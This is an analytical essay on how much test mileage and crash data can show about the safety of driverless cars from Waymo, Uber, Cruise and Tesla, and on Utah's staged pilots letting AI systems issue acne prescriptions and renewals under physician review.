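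The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars are much safer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from the vehicle rather than the software. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on driving as it is now, and that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers alone. The adjustment also omits time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

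Driverless cars also often travel empty, which complicates comparisons with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all US operators and found that the driverless car was empty in 52% of crashes. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those with a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These percentages don't measure how often the cars crash. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

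Waymo also pools miles from every software version, although a new version could be worse than the old ones. By the rule of three, 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a version beats the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, and the fleet now drives that far in less than four weeks. But this test only works after release, when the new version is already carrying passengers.

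### The count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Teoh and his co-authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the human figure, whereas Teoh's team removed from the driverless figure every incident that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

The three researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, describing 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't real crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They settled most cases when two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. They judged 22% of the crashes to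 be reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. At the human rate they would have had about 200 such crashes, so their rate was 68% lower. For crashes with injuries, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. This close agreement between two different methods is better evidence than either result alone, though both depend on mileage that Waymo supplied.

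The studies agree less on individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, which may explain part of the gap in San Francisco. Location probably explains more of it. IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, including its quieter parts, which is a harder standard for cars that work mainly in the dense centre.

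Judging crashes from written descriptions has its own weakness, because the operators write them. Jang gave such descriptions to a language model, which identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded point of impact showed that it had hit the other vehicle. People may read the descriptions more sceptically. Teoh and colleagues also consider their method unsustainable, because researchers cannot keep reading every report as the fleets grow.

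US companies must report crashes but not the distance their cars drive, and Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless miles in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but could not say whether either number was good or bad. A company with a poor record has a reason to keep its mileage private, so Waymo's results may not be typical of the industry.

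Jang's study avoids the problem by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more severe rear-end collisions across all operators, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. Excluding the operator that dominates the data gives a similar ratio, but with wide uncertainty. These ratios cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often overall.

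### Why deaths remain an open question

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had driven that far without a death, the rule of three would have given almost 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this level of confidence takes 275 million miles without a death.

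At least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars. The first happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. A Tesla going about 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to *waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a summary by the law firm Hastings and Hastings.

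The second killed a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, on September 14, 2025. In a report to NHTSA that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, Waymo wrote that its car was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that the driver of another car involved in the crash fled. The third was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

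Only the first two crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would cause two deaths or fewer over that distance about 43% of the time, so this count would not be unusual for a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo's own method counts crashes regardless of fault. The Waymo did not run into anyone in any of these crashes, but many human drivers in fatal crashes are also blameless, and a fair comparison that left out the Waymo crashes would have to leave out theirs too.

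By that method, the San Francisco and Tempe crashes should be two of the three in Waymo's category for serious injury or death. Human drivers have about one death for every 20 crashes in this category. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's crashes are unusually deadly, but they illustrate why a 95% fall in serious crashes doesn't necessarily mean a 95% fall in deaths.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low. It cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, instead. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

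When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver. He called its claims to be saving lives "hype". The fleet's growth has since cut the 20 years to about two, but the deaths have raised the number of miles needed. If these three crashes are the only fatal ones and each killed one person, Waymo needs about 710 million miles in total, without a fourth death, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, it would get there in the second half of 2028, if no software update makes the cars more dangerous.

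### Freeways

All these comparisons cover only surface streets. Waymo leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. But by November 2026 it was offering freeway rides in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Earlier that year, several cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo issued a recall (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the cars, and Waymo took corrective steps. Even after that, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). On November 11 the DMV barred the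 cars from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer.

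Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures, so these incidents would not have raised any of the crash rates in its tables. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, because the cars had endangered workers by driving where they should not have been.

Waymo's record on surface streets would be a poor guide to its safety on freeways even without construction zones. About 63% of the 841 injury crashes its cars avoided were collisions between vehicles at intersections or crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. These crashes are rare on freeways, so the cars' skill at avoiding them matters little there.

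To show that a software fix works, Waymo has to test it in the situation where the old software failed. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 5,000 miles, and Waymo wants to show that the new software wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. It would need to encounter 3,000 closures without an error, which would take 15 million freeway miles. Waymo could test the fix much faster by staging closures on a track, if it can reproduce whatever caused the original error.

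An earlier software update, released late in 2025, did not stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after the update, which was meant to prevent them, and that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars. The agency is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026. Teoh and colleagues note that the nine-year-old had minor injuries.

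### What the miles cost, and who funded them

Alphabet does not report Waymo's costs separately. It includes them in its Other Bets segment, along with businesses such as drone delivery. The segment had an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 40 million driverless miles. If the whole loss had been Waymo's, each mile would have cost about $110. Much of the money presumably went into engineering that Waymo would have needed regardless of how much its cars drove, so an additional mile costs far less.

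Passengers' fares contributed little at first. At 50,000 paid rides a week, the number Koopman used, and an assumed fare of $20, passengers would pay $52 million a year, or about 1% of that loss. Investors cover the rest. Waymo first took outside money in 2020, in a round that began at $2.25 billion, then raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in early 2026, with Alphabet among the investors. Koopman worries that pressure to justify such sums could lead the company to expand faster than is safe.

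Other road users did not choose to take part, but those on surface streets have probably benefited. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18% of the human rate, so the total number of these crashes fell if more than about 18% of the cars' miles replaced human driving. Road workers on the closed freeways were exposed to a risk that brought them no benefit and that nobody has measured.

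## Uber, Cruise and Tesla: who bore the risk of road testing

Waymo paid trained people to supervise its cars for more than a decade before running any without them. Uber cut spending on that supervision, and Tesla has its customers do it. Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, put driverless taxis on San Francisco's streets around the same time as Waymo, then misled regulators about a serious crash.

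### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

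The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

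The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Vasquez had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver who braked within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend before the crash site could have stopped in time.

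Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. If an operator costs $25 an hour and a car averages 25 miles per hour, removing the second person saves $1 a mile. Uber also pointed a camera at each driver but seldom checked the footage. The footage it did check showed 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year.

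Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together.

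Uber's cars had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, after 50,000 laps without a death, the risk could still plausibly be as high as about 1 death in 17,000 laps, whereas human drivers would cause about 1 in 8 million laps. Earlier crashes gave little warning either, since in 33 of the 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car.

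Uber's test laps had already exposed the problem that killed Herzberg. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training course included motorised dummies that did the same. Uber had prepared its operators for this hazard, but its software did not account for it. Uber needed someone responsible for acting on what its operators already knew, rather than more test miles, but it had no dedicated safety manager at the time.

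### What followed for Uber, Vasquez and the family

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on terms that their lawyer did not disclose (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). A year later, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Meyer, 2019, *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death*).

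Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

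The law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to react instantly in such a situation. Herzberg would have been in view for almost four seconds, so Vasquez did not have to react instantly. She had to stay alert on a route she had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode, which people are bad at doing. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

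Uber recovered fairly quickly from the crash. It stopped road tests everywhere the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. By December 2018 it was testing again in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund then invested $1 billion in the self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), Toyota's law firm. In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to the start-up Aurora in a deal that valued it at $4 billion, and invested $400 million in Aurora (Silicon Republic, *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies*, 2020). The investors lost money on paper, but it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the crash.

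### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise called the first impact unavoidable, and a human driver might also have hit the pedestrian, but the software caused the car to drag her afterward. People are trapped under cars so rarely that a test fleet could drive for years without encountering the situation, though engineers could have simulated it.

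Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators. They relied on a video of the crash to show what had happened, but CarExpert reports that technical problems stopped it from playing properly. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permit on October 24, according to Luu's summary of a later investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise then halted its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

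GM blamed poor leadership at Cruise, whose executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). But the law firm was working for both companies, and its report does not cover GM's internal discussions, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out. The report is therefore weak evidence about how far up the corporate hierarchy responsibility went.

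Cruise paid small fines: $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to end a criminal case brought by the Justice Department. All three concerned what Cruise had told the authorities. According to press reports, it settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on the company since 2016.

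### Did Cruise fail because of bad testing or concealment?

Uber's car killed someone after the company had removed several safeguards, and investors put $1 billion into its self-driving unit the following year. Cruise's taxi business ended within 14 months of a crash in which its car injured someone whom another driver had already hit. Uber fared better even though its testing did more harm. The most obvious difference is that Cruise had misled its regulators.

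The comparison is imperfect, though. The DMV's main reasons for suspending Cruise were that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were not safe for the public. The department had also made Cruise halve its fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine, and it barred Waymo from freeways in 2026 before anyone was hurt. So regulators do act on bad driving alone. When GM withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Its subsidiary Cruise was losing billions and might have closed anyway.

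Still, the earlier restriction had let Cruise keep operating with half its fleet. Concealment probably turned that restriction into a shutdown, because a regulator that relies on a company's own crash reports cannot supervise a company that misleads it. Market pressure came later, when GM had to decide whether to keep paying for a service that had lost its permit and much of its credibility. The case is therefore better evidence that regulators punish concealment than that investors punish bad testing.

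### Tesla's customers as safety drivers

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Tesla acknowledges in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that the system requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions by the end of September 2026, according to Su's Chinese report on the company's results, *Tesla accelerates its break with the "old story"* (2026).

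Tesla's customers had driven 10.1 billion miles with FSD by May 2026, nearly 3.8 billion of them on city streets, and were adding 28.8 million a day (Tesla North's *Tesla Needed 10 Billion Miles to Unlock True Self-Driving* (2026)). At that pace, the total would be about 16 billion by December. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles.

Hiring people to supervise the first 10 billion miles would have cost Tesla more than $6 billion, assuming $25 an hour and an average speed of 40 miles per hour. Instead, its customers buy the test car, pay for the software and supervise it themselves. Most would have made these trips anyway, so they give up less than $6 billion worth of time, and many presumably enjoy the help. But they also accept a legal risk, because Tesla has not taken over responsibility from owners who use FSD (Particle.news, *Tesla FSD Passes 10 Billion Miles With Consumer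 Autonomy Still Distant*).

Courts have not always held the driver solely liable. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla owner using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through an intersection and hit a couple standing beside a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In 2023 a California jury had cleared the company in a case over an owner's death.

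Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in 2016 that regulators would want about 6 billion miles of driving. In January 2026, when Tesla's fleet had driven about 7 billion, he said that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion, Electrek reported. The fleet passed 10 billion within months, but owners still had to supervise. That figure is close to the 11 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a 20% reduction in deaths, but their calculation assumes that the car drives itself.

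### Why supervised miles mislead

A supervised mile tests the software and the driver together. If the software would cause a crash once every p miles, and the driver prevents a share c of those crashes, then crashes occur only once every p / (1 − c) miles. Calculating p from the crash record therefore requires knowing c.

Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles driven with Full Self-Driving, compared with one per 660,000 miles for typical US driving.

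| Share of crashes the driver prevents | Miles per major crash if nobody supervised | Compared with typical US driving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.65 million | 4 times safer |
| 90% | 530,000 | slightly more dangerous |
| 99% | 53,000 | 12 times more dangerous |

The same excellent record is consistent with all three rows. Another 10 billion miles would give a more precise estimate of the combined crash rate, but would not narrow the range, because the added miles contain no information about c.

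Tesla could estimate c by replaying each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done, but outsiders would need access to the recordings to check the result. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, so if they switch it off in heavy snow or near a chaotic school gate, those miles are missing from the record.

The share of errors that drivers catch can also change. Suppose the software improves from one dangerous error every 10,000 miles to one every 100,000, but its drivers become less attentive as a result and catch 90% of errors instead of 99%. The crash rate stays the same. Without the driver, the car would then crash at ten times its recorded rate.

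Supervised miles still help Tesla find faults and collect examples of rare situations. The combined rate is the right measure of how safe FSD is as Tesla sells it today. Researchers dispute even that comparison. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) finds that reported crashes have risen faster than miles. Motorhead is a blog highly critical of Tesla, but its counts come from crash reports filed with NHTSA.

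### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its taxis in January 2026. In July its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). An average American driver would have a 28% chance of covering that distance without a reported crash. The claim also depends on what Tesla considers "notable", since Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July.

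By the end of September, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor and had 24 crashes, or about one every 80,000 miles. The average driver has one reported crash every 300,000 miles, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't. If only 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, the share that Teoh and colleagues found across several companies, it had about five, or one every 400,000 miles. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the human rate to almost twice it.

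Some of the injury reports are equally hard to interpret. In one from Dallas, summarised in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a taxi hit a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its September launch in Austin (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to the Turkish technology site Webtekno, four happened at about 5 miles per hour or less during driverless service, and the two that involved injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board.

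Remote operators sometimes drove Tesla's taxis even when no one was inside. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator had control of the car, three of them since January. It found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. If remote operators often take over in difficult spots, Tesla's driverless miles have the same problem as its supervised miles, though to a lesser degree.

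Tesla's driverless record is too short to judge its safety on serious injuries. Against the benchmark that Waymo uses, Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash, seven times what it had driven by September. Musk told investors in July that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and bring an immediate clampdown by regulators, according to a transcript published by AllMind. Motorhead has since counted a driverless crash that sent someone to hospital, and Tesla has kept the service running.

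### The people who never agreed

Vasquez took a job and Tesla's customers clicked through terms, but Elaine Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco and Naibel Benavides Leon had not agreed to any part in road testing. Critics object that developers are experimenting on people who have not consented and can opt out only by staying off the street.

Developers can reply that nobody consents to human drivers either. Pedestrians share the road with drunk drivers and teenagers on their first lesson, and a city could not get consent from everyone who might cross a street. If a test car is no more dangerous than the driver it replaces, the people around it are no worse off.

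The argument that road testing adds no risk holds when the test car is as safe as a human driver and replaces a trip someone would have driven anyway. Uber's cars in Tempe did not replace such trips. The company had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017, so its cars were on the road only to collect data. They added traffic, and so would have added some risk even if they had been as safe as human drivers. The argument is stronger for Tesla, whose customers mostly drive trips they would have made anyway.

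The other condition is harder to meet because developers test a car before they know how dangerous it is. An attentive supervisor can keep the risk close to that of ordinary driving, so the case for testing without individual consent depends heavily on the supervision that Uber had cut.

Society has at least made collective decisions about human drivers, through licensing, compulsory insurance and traffic law. An elected government could similarly consent to testing on its residents' behalf if it examined the plans first. Arizona had no process for examining test plans when Herzberg died, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the crash's contributing factors. Herzberg had no home address and was on foot at ten at night. People in her position are among the most exposed to such tests, even though they are among the least likely to buy the car.

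## Rules that name a number: test miles in California, reviewed prescriptions in Utah

California, unlike Arizona in 2018, examines companies' test plans, and since April 2026 its rules have also set minimum test distances. A light driverless vehicle must cover 100,000 test miles before it can enter commercial service. Utah lets an AI system prescribe acne medicine, but physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.

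### California's test miles

Companies in California must test autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to run a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which brings the total for heavy vehicles to a million miles.

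California previously excluded autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that driverless trucking advanced in Texas in the meantime. Truck companies can count some of the miles they drove elsewhere toward the required million. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* gives the limit as 400,000 miles, while the law firm Covington says that 200,000 of the million must be in California. The two figures agree if the 400,000 applies to each phase.

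To get a permit, a company must drive the required test miles, submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and show that it could pay damages. The DMV evaluates the safety case and can bring in outside experts. Before granting a commercial permit, it must also find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define. Federal practice is much looser. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which it does not approve or comment on. Covington says most companies have sent in high-level descriptions of their products.

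A company must modify its permit for seven kinds of change, from a new level of automation to new days of operation. A modification requires further mileage and paperwork. Requiring new evidence when conditions change is one way to deal with the transfer assumption, but applying the same process to every software update would be unworkable.

### What a clean phase would prove

By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the limit is about 32 times the human rate. Driving 500,000 miles without a crash would lower the limit to about three times the human rate. If the benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, the limits are 18 and 1.8 times the human rate.

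A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a reported crash. The distance is far too short to test for deaths, since finishing it without one would only rule out death rates above about 5,500 times the human rate.

These calculations also make the rule look stricter than it is, because the minimum only sets a distance. A company whose car crashes twice in 50,000 miles still meets the minimum, and the DMV has to judge how much the crashes matter.

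The first phase proves even less about driverless operation because, as with Tesla's customers, a clean record with a safety driver does not show how many crashes the driver prevented. Uber's cars had covered about 560,000 miles on a single route in Tempe, 11 times California's minimum for the first phase, before one of them killed Elaine Herzberg.

### What the minimum is for

A short test works well for finding frequent faults. If a car stalls or brakes hard for no reason once every 5,000 miles, it will probably do so about ten times in a phase. The chance that the fault never appears is about 1 in 22,000. Companies now have to report system failures, hard braking and stalled vehicles, along with crashes and miles driven. The mileage reports may be the most useful, because they could make it possible to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors too.

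A driverless phase of 50,000 miles also exposes the public to little risk. Even a car 30 times as dangerous as a human driver would have only about three reported crashes over that distance and injure about one person. If the company and the DMV examine the results closely before the fleet grows, they can catch a very dangerous car while few people have been hurt.

The minimum costs an established company almost nothing. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A start-up with one car, averaging 25 miles per hour for 2,000 hours a year, would need a year for each phase. Paying a safety driver $25 an hour for the first phase would cost it $50,000. A truck averaging 50 miles per hour would need 10,000 hours to drive the supervised half million miles, which would cost $250,000 at the same wage. That is small compared with the cost of developing a driverless truck, but it is a bigger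 burden for a small company than for a large one.

The truck developer Kodiak welcomed the rules, saying they allow innovation while keeping strong state oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company that already has miles from other states may not mind a requirement that slows newcomers. The California Teamsters, a union, have promised to fight the rules in court.

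The safety case probably protects the public more than the mileage does, if the DMV reads it critically. An assessor could have found the fault in Uber's software by asking how it handled people crossing outside a crosswalk. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or area after issuing a permit. When it barred Waymo from freeways in November, the company had driven more than 5,000 times the driverless minimum, counting its miles nationwide.

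### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the regulator in that field agrees. In October 2026 the office let Nolla Health, a New York company, issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the company's system chooses a treatment.

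The pilot is a *staged rollout*, in which deployment widens or supervision loosens in steps as evidence comes in. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, the system issues prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews them all afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician checks a 10% sample every month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a human.

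An earlier pilot, run by Doctronic, covers only renewals of medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out similar stages with larger numbers.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each case beforehand | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
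| Physicians review each case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | 10% a month | 5–10% a month |
| Error rate excluded by a clean first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Error rate excluded if the second stage is clean too | 0.6% | 0.24% |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. If the physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. The state applies a stricter standard to "hard stops", the rules that block unsuitable patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system must not miss any.

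Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients was weaker than it looks because it covered a list of 192 drugs. That would have averaged 1.3 patients per drug, and with a few common medicines dominating, many drugs would have had none. The state has since changed the agreement to require 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can leave the first stage. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, the total is 2,250. Even then, the five drugs in the class that prevents blood clots would average only 50 prescriptions each.

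### Agreement with a physician

Supervised prescribing is more informative than supervised driving because a prescription can wait for review. A safety driver who takes the wheel never finds out whether the car would have braked, while a physician sees what the system would have done in every case and can record each mistake before it reaches a patient.

This works only if the physicians judge each case for themselves. After dozens of sensible prescriptions, a reviewer may start approving them by habit. Nolla's use of two independent physicians reduces that danger, though both could still defer to the system.

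Physicians can also agree with the system and be wrong. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, neither the system nor a reviewer who sees the same answers will know about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses a version of this problem when it considers whether Doctronic should need access to the records of a patient's regular doctor.

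Both companies had evidence from before their pilots. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases. If none of those cases had revealed a serious error, the rule of three would limit the rate of serious errors to 3 in 10,000, but only for patients like those in the test. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another 90 days.

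### Why a few hundred patients may be enough for acne

Suppose Nolla's system makes no errors in 500 patients and then treats 10,000 more. Its error rate could still be just under 0.6%, which would mean almost 60 bad prescriptions. Most would probably cause irritated skin or fail to improve the acne, and these problems should show up in patients' weekly check-ins. If the errors involved blood thinners instead, some patients might bleed dangerously or have a stroke.

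The trial size is the same in both cases, so the evidence for acne is no stronger. A small trial is defensible for acne because the errors it could miss do little damage and a doctor can usually reverse them. The state says it follows a similar rule and is less willing to test a use where a wrong answer does more harm or is harder to undo.

Nolla's limits keep the potential harm low. The system can choose only topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must also turn away or refer minors, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and people with severe acne. These restrictions probably contribute more to safety than the first 100 reviews.

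Prescribing even a mild acne cream carries some risk, because the patient's spot may be something worse and a wrong diagnosis could delay treatment. If that happened to 1 patient in 10,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of even one case among the first 500 patients.

Fadul would like to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control. The low-risk argument would not apply to contraceptive pills, some of which can cause blood clots. Clots are so rare that a trial of 500 women would probably miss even a large increase.

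Doctronic's pilot is harder to defend on these grounds. Its drug list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as antidepressants and heart drugs. A clinician has already chosen the medicine, which removes some of the risk, but the system still has to notice when a patient should stop taking it. The state has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones.

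Some doctors want more evidence before any AI prescribes. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts think such systems should meet standards comparable to those for physicians, who train for years before getting a licence. Utah's stages resemble that training, in which senior doctors supervise juniors less as they gain experience. But junior doctors are tested on far more than one skin condition, and a few hundred supervised cases would be a very short training.

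### Who pays the physicians, and who is liable

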